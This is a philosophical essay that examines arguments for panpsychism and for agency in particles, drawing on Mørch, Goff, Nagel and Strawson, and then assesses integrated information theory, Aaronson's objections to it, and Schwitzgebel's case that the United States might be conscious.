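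Whitehead agreed that we should model causation on experience, but he chose the experience of remembering and perceiving. He thought the world consists of momentary events of experience, and he found causation in the relation between a memory or perception and its object. If I remember a loud bang, the memory seems to come from the bang. His follower Charles Hartshorne described memory and perception as effects whose causes are given in them. On this view I know causation by being affected, whereas Leibniz, Schopenhauer and James thought I know it by doing something or by being moved to do it.

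Even if Whitehead's version of the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that causes are agents, because it models causation on memory rather than willing. An electron that repels its neighbour would be doing something like trying if willing were the model, but on Whitehead's model it is only registering what has just happened to it. That would give the electron experience, and perhaps a trace of information, but no goal.

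### The argument in reverse

Anyone who finds panpsychism incredible can accept that the premises lead to it and reject one of them for that reason. David Hume did something like this in a footnote of 1748. He rejected the suggestion that we get the idea of power from the strain we feel when we push against something, partly because we also attribute power to lifeless matter, which can't feel strain. He admitted that the feeling enters into the ordinary, inaccurate idea of power. Mørch infers that, from the beginning, resistance to panpsychism helped lead philosophers to reduce causation to regular succession. One footnote is weak evidence about a whole tradition, but it does show that Hume saw the connection.

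Thomas Reid accepted much more of the argument. He agreed that we can conceive of active power only through our consciousness of exerting it, and he thought that nothing could exert it without will and intelligence. But he regarded panpsychism as primitive, so he denied that lifeless things have any powers and concluded that God moves them. He therefore thought that all causes in the strict sense are agents, and that there are far fewer of them than people suppose.

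Other critics wanted to remove causes from science altogether. The physicist Ernst Mach saw a strong trace of "fetishism", meaning something like belief in spirits, in the ideas of cause and effect. He wanted physicists to describe only how quantities depend on one another, as geometers describe how the angles of a triangle depend on one another without treating any angle as a cause. He took the opposite view to Schopenhauer's on will and force, suggesting that the accelerations of masses might eventually make the will clearer. In 1912 Bertrand Russell wrote that the law of causality, like the monarchy, survives only because people wrongly suppose that it does no harm. He thought one benefit of dropping the law would be losing the analogy with human volition.

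More recent critics have mostly accepted that powers are real and rejected other parts of the argument. In 1971, Edward Madden and Peter Hare rejected the second premise, arguing that we perceive power directly in the physical world. David Armstrong worried about a different likeness between powers and minds. A fragile glass that nobody strikes still "points" to a shattering that never happens, much as a thought can be about something that doesn't exist. If this pointing is a basic feature of the glass, he argued, then everything has what many philosophers regard as the mark of the mental. He concluded that fragility must depend on laws of nature instead. C. B. Martin and Karl Pfeifer concluded that the usual definitions of being about something need replacing if a glass fits them. This seems the more natural response, since nobody thought that the glass was thinking about anything.

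These reversals are only as strong as the reasons to think panpsychism is false. Mørch observes that philosophers now take panpsychism too seriously to reject a premise simply because it leads to it. That seems fair, but it doesn't show that the premises are true. She thinks the argument is valid, and it seems to be.

### Do we feel ourselves making things happen?

The second premise is the most controversial. Hume's main objection was that we experience only a regular sequence of willing and movement. I decide to raise my arm and it goes up, and after many repetitions I come to expect this. But I can easily imagine deciding to raise it and it not moving. Hume thought that if I had felt a real power, I couldn't imagine the cause without its effect, at least when nothing interferes. Mørch concedes that willing fails this test. It fails even when the effect is in the mind, because someone can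 try to remember a name and fail.

One possible reply is that the test is too strict. People can feel whether they are raising an arm or someone is lifting it for them, without having to infer this from past experience. Collisions between solid objects also immediately look causal, as the psychologist Albert Michotte emphasised, but objects that don't affect each other can easily be made to look the same way. Mørch thinks that people are much more reliable about whether they are acting. She also cites research suggesting that felt effort tends to track the energy that the body uses.

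People are sometimes wrong about whether they are causing a movement. Ouija board users, for example, push the pointer while sincerely denying it. Even if we were never wrong about this, it wouldn't show that we experience the nature of the power by which we act. Nobody could learn what petrol is from a fuel gauge, even one that tracks the amount in the tank very well.

In *Phenomenal Powers*, Mørch prefers a different reply, close to Schopenhauer's appeal to motives. She looks for power in the link between a feeling and the attempt it leads to, rather than between the attempt and the movement. Pain makes people try to avoid it. Someone who can't move may fail, but pain only has to produce the attempt. People who put up with pain while cleaning a wound aren't counterexamples either, because another motive interferes.

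Mørch admits that one can at least seem to imagine pain that has no effects. But she finds it inconceivable that pain, because of how it feels, could make someone do anything other than try to avoid it. She gives the example of Maya, who was born unable to feel pain and has grown up without learning that people dislike it. When the condition disappears, Maya, who is fascinated by the study of experience, touches a live wire and endures the pain until someone turns off the current. She hasn't seen pain lead to avoidance even in her own case. Mørch thinks Maya would still know at once that the pain would have made her try to get away if she hadn't been so curious. By contrast, nobody could work out what a moving billiard ball does to another one just by looking at the first ball.

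*Revelation, Consciousness+ and the Phenomenal Powers View* (Goff 2018) rejects this, although Goff is a panpsychist. He says he can conceive of a creature that pursues pain because of how pain feels. Such a creature would be deeply irrational, and he thinks we mistake its irrationality for impossibility. He compares it with a creature whose colour experiences have swapped their effects, so that its experience of red does what green does in us, and vice versa. This second creature seems odd at most. Goff argues that colour experiences presumably have as much causal power as pains, so if introspection revealed causal power, the colour swap should seem as absurd as pursuing pain for how it feels.

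Mørch answers by taking rationality out of the example. She says that even if there were no facts about what is good or bad for anyone, so that pursuing pain wasn't a mistake, it would be no easier to imagine pain attracting someone because of how it feels.

A disagreement about what two philosophers can conceive of is hard to settle. Maya's story doesn't help much, because Mørch grants that nobody could run the experiment and that, strictly speaking, the story shows only what we think Maya could predict. Goff's comparison with colour is more useful. Even if he is wrong about pain, a panpsychist who uses pain as the model has to suppose that whatever an electron feels is more like pain than like seeing red.

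Mørch's example also raises a difficulty about agency, because the pain is the cause and Maya is the one it acts on. If all causes are like pains, they are more like motives than agents, although each would need some kind of agent to act on.

### From human powers to stones

Followers of Hume deny the first premise. They say that calling one thing the cause of another just means that things of the first kind are regularly followed by things of the second. The standard objection is that this would make the regularity of the world an enormous coincidence, but Armstrong's laws would also remove the coincidence, without putting a power in each object. Mørch suggests using the second premise to defend the first. If we experience our own powers, then some physical things, namely human beings, have powers, and it is natural to suppose that causation is the same kind of thing everywhere.

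The argument that all causes are agents, based on one's own experience of acting, generalises from a single case, like the argument from analogy for other minds. It has one advantage over that argument, since the same physical laws seem to cover arms and stones. But these laws describe how arms and stones move, and people who agree on that can still disagree about what, if anything, makes them move.

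Someone could accept the first two premises and reject the third. On this view stones do have powers, but humans have no idea what those powers are like in themselves. Mørch grants that there is no clear reason why reality should be limited to what people can conceive of. She also considers the reply that we could subtract the mental part from our idea of mental power, but she thinks nothing positive would be left. Pain moves us because of how it feels, and it is hard to say what an unfelt motive would be like.

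Her main defence of the third premise appeals to scientific method. For all we know, a theory that no human could ever understand explains gravity better than general relativity does. Physicists don't give up general relativity for that reason, and she thinks we shouldn't give up a good positive theory of causation because of powers that nobody can describe. But this comparison makes panpsychism look better supported than it is. Physicists accepted general relativity because it correctly predicted things that its rivals got wrong, such as how much the sun bends starlight. The view that stones have mental powers doesn't predict anything about stones that physics doesn't already predict, so someone who declines to guess at the nature of a stone's power isn't giving up a successful theory.

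Mørch also argues that it is simpler to posit one kind of power than two. This gives anyone who is already sure that some powers are mental a reason to prefer the view that all of them are. She calls all the premises highly controversial but defensible, which seems right, though an argument that needs three such premises can't be very strong.

### Goff's free particles

Goff's argument for agency in electrons starts from free will and doesn't require anyone to feel a causal power. In *Panpsychism and Free Will*, he gives the example of Sarah, who raises her hand to ask a question after a talk. On the orthodox view, her desire to ask a question and her belief that raising her hand is the way to do it together cause her hand to go up. According to agent causation theories, Sarah herself causes it to go up. Goff considers the libertarian version, which adds that nothing causes her to cause it.

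The usual objection is that an uncaused choice would be random, like the decay of a radioactive atom. The philosopher E. J. Lowe answered that a choice differs from a random event because the person is responding to a reason. Sarah has something important to contribute, and she responds to this reason for raising her hand. Goff thinks this is right but incomplete, because people also respond to what they feel like doing. His example is Anushka, who believes she ought to be vegan but craves the cheese in front of her and finally gives in. Some animals may respond only to inclinations like this, because they have no concept of reasons.

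Pan-agentialism extends this simpler kind of choice to all of nature. Philosophers who believe in powers usually think that each power has a trigger. For example, a hard knock triggers the fragility of a glass, and the glass breaks. Each event then sets off the next. Goff proposes that powers have no triggers, and that a power operates when, and only when, the thing that has it chooses.

Physicists can nevertheless predict very accurately what particles will do, which is surprising if particles are free. Goff explains this with a principle he calls Desire Magnetism. Under this principle, a creature with no idea of reasons will inevitably do something if it is strongly inclined to do it, has no inclination against it, and is aware that it can, unless something changes before it has a chance to choose. A toddler who wants some cheese, can reach it, and is too young to have second thoughts will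 certainly go for it. Goff supposes that earlier particles give later ones strong inclinations and that the later ones follow them, so the laws of physics describe what free but very simple agents always choose. For a process that goes one way 90% of the time, he suggests that the particle has a single power to produce an event with those odds.

Goff says it is metaphysically necessary that the particle follows its inclinations, which raises the question of how it could have done otherwise. He answers by comparing the particle with God. An omnipotent and perfectly good God would be able to torture children for fun but would not do it in any possible world. Similarly, Goff thinks the particle is able to refrain from following its inclinations even though it never will, so earlier events make its choice inevitable without compelling it.

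This may be coherent, but the freedom it gives particles is insubstantial. A person who never does otherwise might have considered it or felt some inclination to, whereas Goff's particle has neither the thought nor the inclination. It is difficult to say what the particle's ability to refrain amounts to, beyond the theory's assertion that it has one.

On Goff's view, people are different because they can respond to reasons as well as inclinations. Someone who knew the laws of physics and the position of every particle in Anushka's body still couldn't predict whether she will eat the cheese. Her choice is a physical event in her brain, so he can say that every caused physical event has a physical cause. But he has to deny that the behaviour of her smallest parts settles what she does, and that claim can be tested empirically. The philosopher David Papineau has argued that nobody has ever found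 an event in the brain that the laws of physics couldn't explain. Goff answers that Papineau doesn't say in detail what we would expect to observe if a large part of the brain had powers of its own. It is also unclear whether the particles in Anushka's hand move against their own inclinations when she resists the cheese for moral reasons, or whether her decision somehow gives them new ones.

### Why Goff's claim is conditional

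Goff argues in the paper that pan-agentialism is plausible if one takes consciousness and libertarian agent causation as basic data, not that it is true or plausible outright. He summarises his conclusion as "if we are radically free, then probably particles are too". Most people who believe in agent causation think it exists only in humans and perhaps some animals, while everywhere else one event simply triggers the next. Goff thinks this makes nature implausibly disunified, because a wholly new kind of causation appears when certain animals do. This problem disappears if all causation is agent causation.

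Goff distinguishes two ways of investigating reality. Conservative naturalists look for the simplest theory that accounts for observation and experiment. Liberal naturalists also accept other data, which might include consciousness, truths about value, or free will. Goff agrees that conservative naturalists should find pan-agentialism absurd, but he wants them to consider the conditional anyway, much as an atheist can discuss what would follow if God existed.

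Even people who aren't conservative naturalists can reject the starting point. Goff regards consciousness as the hardest of these data to deny, and free will in his sense is much easier to doubt. When I choose tea over coffee, I usually don't notice anything making me choose it, but there may be a cause I don't notice, as Spinoza argued with his example of the stone. Many philosophers also think that a choice can be free even if it has prior causes, if they are the right sort, such as the person's own beliefs and values.

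Goff answers such doubts with Lowe's argument that if prior causes produce all our decisions, reasons play no part in explaining what we do. Someone who denies that people respond to reasons but trusts their own scientific reasoning might then be applying a double standard. But this charge depends on Lowe being right that caused decisions can't be responses to reasons. A chess player who moves her queen because she saw it was under attack seems to be responding to a reason, and her move also seems to have a cause.

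People can also argue from the conditional in the opposite direction, as Hume and Reid did with the older argument. If believing in uncaused human choices leads to believing that electrons choose, many people will take this as another reason to doubt that human choices are uncaused.

Goff makes bolder claims in his book *Why? The Purpose of the Universe* (2023). According to Hyland's *Book Review*, he connects pan-agentialism with David Bohm's interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which a wave guides the particles. Goff suggests that the wave gives particles inclinations rather than dragging them along, and that they behave as quantum mechanics predicts because they freely follow these inclinations. He now describes this as the most basic kind of rational response, on the grounds that it is rational to do what you feel like doing.

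*Raiders of the lost purpose (3)* (Mapping Ignorance, 2024) objects that "because it feels like doing it" is a pseudo-explanation, like the claim by Molière's doctor that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. The objection is too broad if it covers animals. "The tiger is hungry" explains a hunt quite well, because we can check when the tiger last ate and predict that it will lose interest after a meal. The objection is much stronger when applied to particles. Our only evidence of what a particle feels like doing is what it does, so attributing a feeling to it doesn't help us predict its behavior.

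### Choosing without a goal

It isn't clear that Goff's particles have the goals or the information that agency normally requires. Goff knows what he is aiming at when he goes to the fridge for a beer, but he admits that the particles don't understand what they bring about. A particle's options appear to it as "brute options", and in the minimal case there is only "DO!", which the particle could in principle decline. The only information it needs is that it has an inclination and can act on it, so it doesn't have to represent other particles or anything that will happen next. Even a sponge larva has far more of what people ordinarily mean by agency than such a particle does.

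Goff tries to connect adult choice to what particles do by considering infants. He thinks a newborn's options are brute, like a particle's. The baby just knows that it can do this or that, and that these options correspond somehow with what it feels inclined to do. As it develops, it comes to represent the options by their effects, such as a raised arm. Adult choice could then grow out of something at least slightly like what a particle does.

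This may be a reasonable account of infants, but they acquire goals because they can remember what they did, notice what followed, and try again, and a particle can do none of these things. Someone who thinks that choice has prior causes could give the same account of how infants learn to aim at things, without supposing that the process began with anything like a particle's choice.

In his book, Goff suggests that the wave function of the whole universe is conscious, is aware of all the future consequences of its options, and chose the best one in the first instants of the Big Bang, which made life possible. Such a universe would be an agent with a goal and complete information. But a tiger needs a complicated nervous system to catch one deer, and it is unclear, as a critic in Mapping Ignorance notes, what could have served that purpose in the early universe.

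Goff's particles choose, which a thermostat does not, but they have nothing like its set temperature or sensor. If Mørch's example of pain is the model instead, an electron might feel something disagreeable when another electron is near and try to get away, which would give it a very simple goal and a little information about its surroundings. But nobody could tell by watching, because the electron would move in exactly the same way if it were obeying a bare "DO!" or felt nothing.

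## If all matter has experience, which whole systems have minds?

Even if electrons have experience, a thermostat, a cell or a firm might have none. Most contemporary panpsychists rely on two arguments that don't depend on the experience of acting. One starts from what physics leaves out, and the other from the difficulty of explaining how unconscious matter could produce consciousness. Both are about what the world is made of, so they leave open which whole systems have minds.

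### What physics leaves out

Physicists can say a great deal about an electron. It has a certain mass, so it resists a push to a certain degree, and it has a negative charge, so it repels other electrons and attracts positrons. All of this is about what the electron does. In the 1920s the physicist Arthur Eddington remarked that our knowledge of the objects of physics consists of readings of pointers and other indicators. He and Bertrand Russell both thought that physics leaves out what matter is like in itself, which philosophers call its intrinsic nature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument for panpsychism that starts from this gap. In steps, it goes roughly like this:

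1. Physics describes only the mathematical structure of matter and how matter tends to behave.
2. Matter must also have an intrinsic nature, because something has to do the behaving.
3. The only intrinsic nature anyone knows of is consciousness, which belongs to the matter of brains.
4. The simplest hypothesis is that other matter has the same sort of nature.
5. So other matter probably involves consciousness too.

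Mørch's remark that whatever has an outside must have an inside is a short version of this argument.

The main physicalist reply is that matter doesn't need an intrinsic nature. According to dispositional essentialists, a description of everything an electron is disposed to do is a complete description of the electron. Their critics object that this leads to a regress. Russell complained that without some limit "all the things in the world will merely be each other's washing". To know what flammability is, we have to know what burning is. If burning is only a disposition to produce something else, we have to know what that is, and so on without end.

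In *Emergent Panpsychism*, Godehard Bruentrup compares physics to chess. The rules of chess define a rook entirely by how it moves, but an actual game also needs something, such as bits of wood, to serve as the pieces. Similarly, software needs hardware and biology needs chemistry. Bruentrup asks what could play this role for physics, and he thinks experience, or something analogous to it, is the only candidate we know of.

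The regress may be less serious than it looks. Children learn the meanings of "buy", "sell" and "price" together, and dispositions might similarly make sense only as a network. The chess example is harder to answer, but a physicalist can grant that matter has an intrinsic nature and say, much as Kant did, that nobody knows what it is.

Panpsychists answer that their hypothesis is at least simple. Goff compares choosing it to physicists' choice of Einstein's special relativity over Lorentz's earlier theory, which made the same predictions but was less simple. But Einstein's theory was complete enough to compare with Lorentz's, whereas nobody has yet derived a human mind from the experiences of particles. Whatever panpsychists have to add to do so will make their theory less simple.

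### Why unconscious matter might not be enough

Thomas Nagel's argument, from 1979, starts from living things rather than from physics:

1. Living organisms consist entirely of matter, and any matter could in principle become part of one.
2. Organisms really do have mental states.
3. All the properties of an organism follow intelligibly from the properties of its parts.
4. Mental states don't follow intelligibly from physical properties alone.
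5. So basic matter has some non-physical properties that, in the right combinations, account for mental states.

Nagel called this panpsychism, but the extra properties needn't be experiences, so panprotopsychists can accept the conclusion as well.

In 2006 Galen Strawson argued for a stronger conclusion, that experience must come from simpler experience. He agreed that liquids arise from molecules that aren't liquid, but he thought this makes sense only because one family of concepts, such as shape, mass, charge and motion, covers both. Someone who understands how water molecules slide past one another can see why water flows. Strawson didn't think any family of concepts could cover both experience and things without experience. His conclusion seems premature, since there may be suitable concepts that nobody has thought of yet.

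Most physicalists who answer Nagel reject the fourth premise or try to show that it doesn't support his conclusion. A popular response is that the gap between experience and physical processes lies in our concepts. We can think about a pain by feeling it or by describing what certain neurons are doing, and these ways of thinking are so different that we can't reason from one to the other, even if both are about the same state. Similarly, a lost walker can't learn from a complete map alone which place is "here", but wouldn't conclude that "here" is an extra place missing from the map.

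Bruentrup isn't satisfied with this reply. He says something has to feel like pain to be pain, so a physicalist who sets the feeling aside is avoiding the question. He also thinks we understand things by breaking them down into their parts, and that this reply doesn't explain how the parts of a brain make up a mind. I think the reply shows that Nagel's gap could exist even if physicalism were true. But it doesn't explain why any brain process feels like something, the question that first drew people to panpsychism.

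The philosopher Zach Blaesi worries that this style of argument might also lead us to put moral properties in particles, since the wrongness of torture is hard to derive from physical facts too. He calls this view "panmoralism" and expects readers to find it absurd. His objection is weaker against anyone who is more certain of their own pain than of moral facts.

### The combination problem

Nagel's argument goes from organisms to particles without addressing the systems in between. If it works, the matter in a thermostat, a liver cell, a firm and a pile of papers has whatever properties make consciousness possible. But neither his argument nor the argument from intrinsic natures gives any reason to think that the thermostat is a subject and the pile isn't, or the other way round.

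It is also hard to see how particles could make up even one human subject. William James argued in 1890 that if you pack a hundred feelings as close together as you can, each is still the same feeling, ignorant of the others. If a feeling belonging to the whole group appeared, it would be a hundred-and-first feeling, and nobody could have deduced it from the first hundred. James thought that nothing combines, and that there are no houses over and above bricks, only the effects that bricks have on our senses. Later philosophers have accepted that bricks can make up a house, but have found it puzzling how feelings could make up a mind.

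Sam Coleman argues that combining subjects is impossible. Suppose one subject experiences only red and another only blue. Each point of view includes the fact that the subject experiences nothing else. A mind that contained both points of view would have to experience only red and only blue, which is a contradiction. If the larger mind experienced red and blue without the "only", the original points of view would not have survived inside it.

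An automaton made of conscious particles, like the one Descartes's demon might build, is especially awkward for panpsychists. Goff thinks we can conceive of one that is physically just like a human being. If such an automaton is possible, the experiences of particles don't add up to a human mind. Many panpsychists reject physicalism because we can conceive of a creature with a human body and no experience at all, so they can't easily dismiss Goff's creature. His argument weakens Nagel's argument much more than the argument from intrinsic natures, which doesn't try to explain human consciousness.

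The character of the combined experience raises further problems. Physics describes only a few basic properties, while people experience an enormous variety of colours, smells and pains. Luke Roelofs suggests that we can't recognise the basic ingredients of these experiences because we never experience them on their own. Visual experience also seems smooth, while a brain consists of separate cells and molecules.

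Panpsychists have proposed three kinds of answer to the main problem:

- **Constitutive panpsychists** say that a human mind consists of smaller experiences in the right relations, much as a party consists of people dancing and drinking. Nobody has to add the party once the guests are doing these things. The difficulty is to say which relation turns small subjects into a larger one.
- **Emergentist panpsychists** say that small subjects cause a new one to exist. On some versions the small subjects continue to exist alongside it. On William Seager's version, they fuse into a single subject and cease to exist. Emergentists need laws that specify when this happens, and a new subject with powers of its own ought to make some observable difference.
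- **Cosmopsychists** start with the whole universe, so they don't have to build a large subject out of small ones. But they have to explain how one subject could contain many, each unaware of most of what the others feel.

Each of these answers leaves open whether a thermostat has a mind. For a constitutive panpsychist, it depends on whether the thermostat's parts stand in the right relation; for an emergentist, on whether those parts satisfy the laws; and for a cosmopsychist, on whether the universe divides at that point.

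### Is there room for an agent?

Constitutive panpsychism fits easily with physics, because every physical event can still have a sufficient physical cause, with experience as the intrinsic nature of the things that do the causing. Bruentrup doubts that this leaves room for agents. On this view, when I pick up a cup, the particles in my brain and arm do all the causing, and my mind as a whole depends on them and adds nothing. Bruentrup thinks agency requires my actions to result from me as a higher-level unity, so it is lost if the particles do everything.

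Chalmers has suggested that the larger mind inherits causal power from its ingredients. Bruentrup thinks "inherits" is misleading, because it suggests that the mind could then do something with the power. He also doubts whether experience matters even in the particles, because the pattern of causes and effects would stay exactly the same if some other intrinsic nature replaced it. He borrows an example from the philosopher Ernest Sosa in which a loud shot kills someone, but a quiet one would have been just as fatal.

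I think the worry about higher-level causes is less serious than the one about experience. A hammer drives in a nail, and so do its molecules, but we don't usually think of them as competing. If I am my particles in a certain arrangement, what they do together is what I do. That is enough for agency in the sense of acting on information in pursuit of goals, though not for the kind Bruentrup wants, in which a person makes a difference that the particles haven't already settled.

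Bruentrup explains his alternative with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, depending on their neighbours. In his example, large patterns occasionally appear, and the cells inside them depart slightly from the rules. Someone who knew only the rules for single cells couldn't predict what would happen next, so the patterns would have causal powers of their own. Bruentrup believes human minds might be like this, but admits that whether anything in nature behaves this way is an empirical question. He mentions quantum entanglement as a possible case, but entanglement isn't special to brains, so it would be a strange way to identify agents.

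### A rule for picking out wholes

Integrated information theory, in which Mørch places her hopes, gives the most explicit rule anyone has proposed for deciding which whole systems are conscious. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced it in 2004.

Tononi starts from features he thinks every experience has, then looks for their physical counterparts. One feature is unity. Someone who sees a blue book has a single experience, not an experience of blue and a separate experience of a book. The physical counterpart of unity is a system whose parts affect one another so thoroughly that it can't be divided without losing something. The measure of this is called phi (Φ).

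The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, gives a simplified version of an early definition. Take a system whose parts update their states by a fixed rule, and divide it into two groups, A and B. Set the states in A at random, keep those in B as they are, and measure in bits how unpredictable the next state of B becomes. Call this EI(A→B). Then do the same in the other direction and add the results:

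Φ(A,B) = EI(A→B) + EI(B→A)

A system's Φ is the value for the division across which the least information flows, with an adjustment so that very lopsided divisions aren't selected automatically.

For example, suppose two lamps can each be on or off. If each lamp copies its own last state, setting one at random makes no difference to the other, so Φ is 0. If each copies the *other's* last state, setting one at random makes the other unpredictable by one bit. This holds in each direction, so Φ is 1 + 1 = 2. Two unconnected pairs of this second kind have a Φ of 0 as a group of four, because no information flows between the pairs.

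Now suppose an engineer adds a faint connection between the pairs, so the group of four gets a small score of its own. The two pairs and the whole group are now all candidates for consciousness, but the theory's exclusion rule allows only the pairs. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) explain in *Integrated information theory* that, under this rule, a patch of matter is conscious only if it scores higher than every other patch that overlaps with it. The current version of the theory uses one measure to pick out these patches and another, still called Φ, for how much consciousness each has. A researcher would also have to try every way of dividing the patch into units and time steps, and keep the one with the highest score.

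Unlike ordinary micropsychism, this rule implies that if a large part of my brain is conscious as a whole, no neuron or electron in that part has any experience of its own, because it would overlap with the larger subject. This is close to Seager's view that small subjects fuse, and Mørch has developed her own version of fusion from the theory. The rule probably also implies that a table as a whole is not conscious, as most micropsychists want, since small clusters of its matter should score higher than the whole.

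But exclusion has the odd consequence that whether a system is conscious depends partly on what is around it, because a change outside could create a larger patch with a higher score. Mørch has objected that this conflicts with another of the theory's starting points, that experience exists for itself. Barrett and colleagues reply that existing for itself means only that consciousness doesn't depend on an outside observer's point of view. This removes the contradiction, but it is still hard to believe that I could stop having experiences because of a new connection between other things.

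### What has anyone measured?

Some evidence fits the theory. Researchers have stimulated people's brains with magnetic pulses and recorded the electrical response. In conscious people the response is varied and spreads widely, but in deep sleep or under anaesthesia it stays local and is much the same across the recording electrodes. Doctors now use an index of this difference to help assess patients with brain injuries. But Barrett and colleagues point out that the index is only a proxy for Φ and that the results arguably also fit rival theories.

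Nobody has calculated Φ for a real physical system, only for toy systems like the lamps. Barrett and colleagues argue that Φ isn't well defined for brains, because the formulas need the probability of each next state given only the present one. Under the usual descriptions of a brain, its next state also depends on earlier ones. So although the rule is explicit, we can't yet use it to conclude anything definite about a particular thermostat, cell or firm.

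### Aaronson's grid

Aaronson's main objection, which doesn't depend on these practical difficulties, is that a high Φ is far too easy to get. He describes a system that only multiplies a list of numbers by a certain matrix, the kind of operation that CD and DVD players use to correct errors. Every large group of outputs depends heavily on every large group of inputs, so Φ comes to half the information in the system. With a list of about 10¹⁴ numbers, which he thinks existing computers could handle, Φ would exceed any plausible figure for a human brain. Aaronson can accept a theory on which thermostats are very slightly conscious, but not one on which an error-correcting system is more conscious than he is.

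Tononi accepted the conclusion. In *Giulio Tononi and Me*, Aaronson reports his reply that even a flat square grid of XOR gates is conscious. (An XOR gate outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.) Aaronson estimates that the Φ of such a grid grows roughly as the square root of the number of gates. A grid of a trillion gates would therefore have about a thousand times the Φ of a grid of a million, and Φ would keep growing without limit as gates were added. A single line of gates has a tiny Φ, however long it is.

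It isn't clear what such scores would mean. Pautz (2015, *What is Integrated Information Theory a Theory Of?*) notes that if a simple grid had ten times the Φ of your brain, it would have ten times your "amount" of consciousness. I can understand one pain being more intense than another, or one scene being more detailed than another, but the number doesn't seem to measure either.

Tononi's first defence is that science often overturns common sense, such as the belief that the sun goes round the earth. Aaronson answers by imagining a thermometer that reads lower in boiling water than in ice. Nobody would call this a discovery about heat, because boiling water is one of the examples we use to define "hot". He thinks we use people and toasters in the same way to define "conscious". *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) similarly tests its model of how likely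 a system is to be conscious by checking that it gives sensible results for a human and a thermostat. A panpsychist might not agree that a toaster clearly lacks consciousness. But Aaronson needs only the weaker claim that a toaster isn't more conscious than a person, and most panpsychists would accept that.

Tononi also appeals to the cerebellum, which has about 69 billion neurons, compared with 16 billion in the cortex. Removing it hardly affects a person's consciousness, and the theory seems to explain why, since the cerebellum's modules have few connections with each other. Aaronson asks how Tononi knows that the cerebellum doesn't have a separate consciousness. This is the problem of other minds within one brain, and the patient's testimony can't solve it, because the patient speaks only for the part that talks. Tononi can reasonably say that a conscious cerebellum is implausible, but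 then he is relying on the kind of judgement that he told Aaronson to ignore about the grid.

Tononi's most unusual argument is about looking at a blank wall. The experience seems empty but has a lot of structure, because every point is to the left or right of others, above or below them, and nearer or further away. He thinks a grid of mechanisms in the brain could produce this experience, and that such a grid could have it on its own. Aaronson replies that a rope also looks structured, with each point between others, yet according to the theory a line of gates has no experience. Even if a grid in my brain explains why I see space as I do, it may do so only because it is connected to the rest of me.

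Barrett and colleagues offer a more modest defence. They suggest describing consciousness along several dimensions, including how much it changes and how complex it is. A large grid of inactive gates would have a high Φ, but it would experience only empty space, without even the passage of time. They add that it would have this experience only when first assembled, because nothing in it changes afterwards. This makes the grid much less impressive. But the point about inactivity doesn't apply to a grid that is processing inputs, so for that case defenders have to rely on the grid's simple structure. They also still have to say that the grid is conscious, which Aaronson found incredible.

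### The dispute about the theory's panpsychism

In 2025, a group of researchers signing as "IIT-Concerned" criticised the theory, partly because it implies panpsychism. They also worried that people might extend moral standing and rights too widely. Tononi and others published replies that year.

In their 2026 paper, Barrett and colleagues argue that their account is panpsychist but that this is not a special problem. On this account, conscious patches fill all of space and time, and every bit of matter belongs to exactly one of them at any moment. Nearly all of the patches have almost no content, and Tononi calls these "ontological dust". Substantial experience appears only where matter is arranged in a very complex way. Barrett and colleagues suggest that people who dislike the word "panpsychism" could call the dust "proto-conscious" and keep "conscious" for cases at least minimally comparable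 to a waking human being.

Barrett and colleagues are right that the theory's panpsychism alone isn't a good reason to reject it. Every account of consciousness has some strange consequence, and materialists haven't explained how unconscious matter produces experience. But this only removes an objection and doesn't provide evidence that dust has experience. Calling dust "proto-conscious" doesn't change much unless the term means that there is nothing it is like to be a speck of dust. In that case supporters would need to say where experience begins, and the theory would lose one of its attractions.

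### Is the United States conscious?

Materialists, like panpsychists, need a rule for picking out which wholes have minds. In 2015 Eric Schwitzgebel argued that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious. Materialists usually think that consciousness depends on how a physical system works, so they should accept that some very strange creatures could have it. Schwitzgebel imagines intelligent squid-like aliens that think partly with detachable limbs, which communicate with the rest of the body by light. He also imagines aliens that look like woolly mammoths but have millions of insects in place of neurons. Both behave much like people.

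If these aliens are conscious, a conscious thing can have separate parts, and those parts can be animals. The United States is also a physical thing with separate, living parts. Its people exchange an enormous amount of information. Together they guard the country's borders, respond to threats, keep records of its past and describe it to other countries. Schwitzgebel challenges readers to name something that matters for consciousness and that the aliens have but the United States lacks. Someone who finds it unbelievable that the United States is conscious can instead treat the argument as a reason to doubt materialism.

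I think the aliens show that a conscious being needn't be in one piece, but the comparison with the United States is weaker. When a president announces a policy, we can explain the announcement by what the president, the advisers and the voters think, without supposing that the nation has a mind. By contrast, no insect in the mammoth's head understands the conversation the mammoth is having, so we need to suppose that the mammoth itself does.

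However, this difference only concerns our evidence. Materialists think consciousness depends on what goes on in the system, and it would be odd if having cleverer parts prevented a whole from being conscious. They could say instead that the country's parts don't work together closely enough. That may well be true, but they would then have to say how closely parts must work together, and why.

Under the exclusion rule, citizens are conscious and their country isn't, but only as long as each citizen's brain is more integrated than the country. Scientific American's *Can Integrated Information Theory Explain Consciousness?* imagines people at a workshop communicating so obsessively that the group's integration score, phi, exceeds that of its members. The group would become conscious, and the individuals would become unconscious "zombies". The same could in principle happen to an infatuated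 couple or to the United States. A materialist who adopts exclusion to avoid a conscious country therefore has to accept that a sufficiently connected country could deprive its citizens of experience. Without exclusion, the country and its citizens could all be conscious at once, which is strange but wouldn't deprive the citizens of experience.

### Would a high score show agency?

An inactive grid of gates could have a very high Φ without pursuing anything, since it has no sensors and does nothing to its surroundings. A thermostat comes much closer to agency, although its Φ is presumably tiny. Φ depends on how the parts of a system affect one another, while agency also depends on how the system uses information about its surroundings. So even if the theory is right about experience, a high Φ wouldn't show that a system is an agent.

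Some supporters of the theory's current version think it can also account for free will. Yurchenko (2024), in *Integrated Information Theory 4.0 is both Weakly Panpsychist and Strongly Dualist*, objects that their account is dualist and resembles the ordinary idea of free will. If a conscious whole did cause things in its own right, that would help with Bruentrup's worry. But the grid would then also cause things in its own right, and it is hard to say what an inactive grid would be free to do.

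Integration may still be useful for studying agency if researchers measure it differently. Aguilera, Alquézar and Bedia think the usual definitions of agency are too loose, so in *Agency and Integrated Information in a Minimal Sensorimotor Model* they test measures of integration on a very simple model that links sensing with movement. In *The integrated information theory of agency*, Desmond and Huneman (2022) propose that these measures are easier to interpret as measures of agency than of consciousness.

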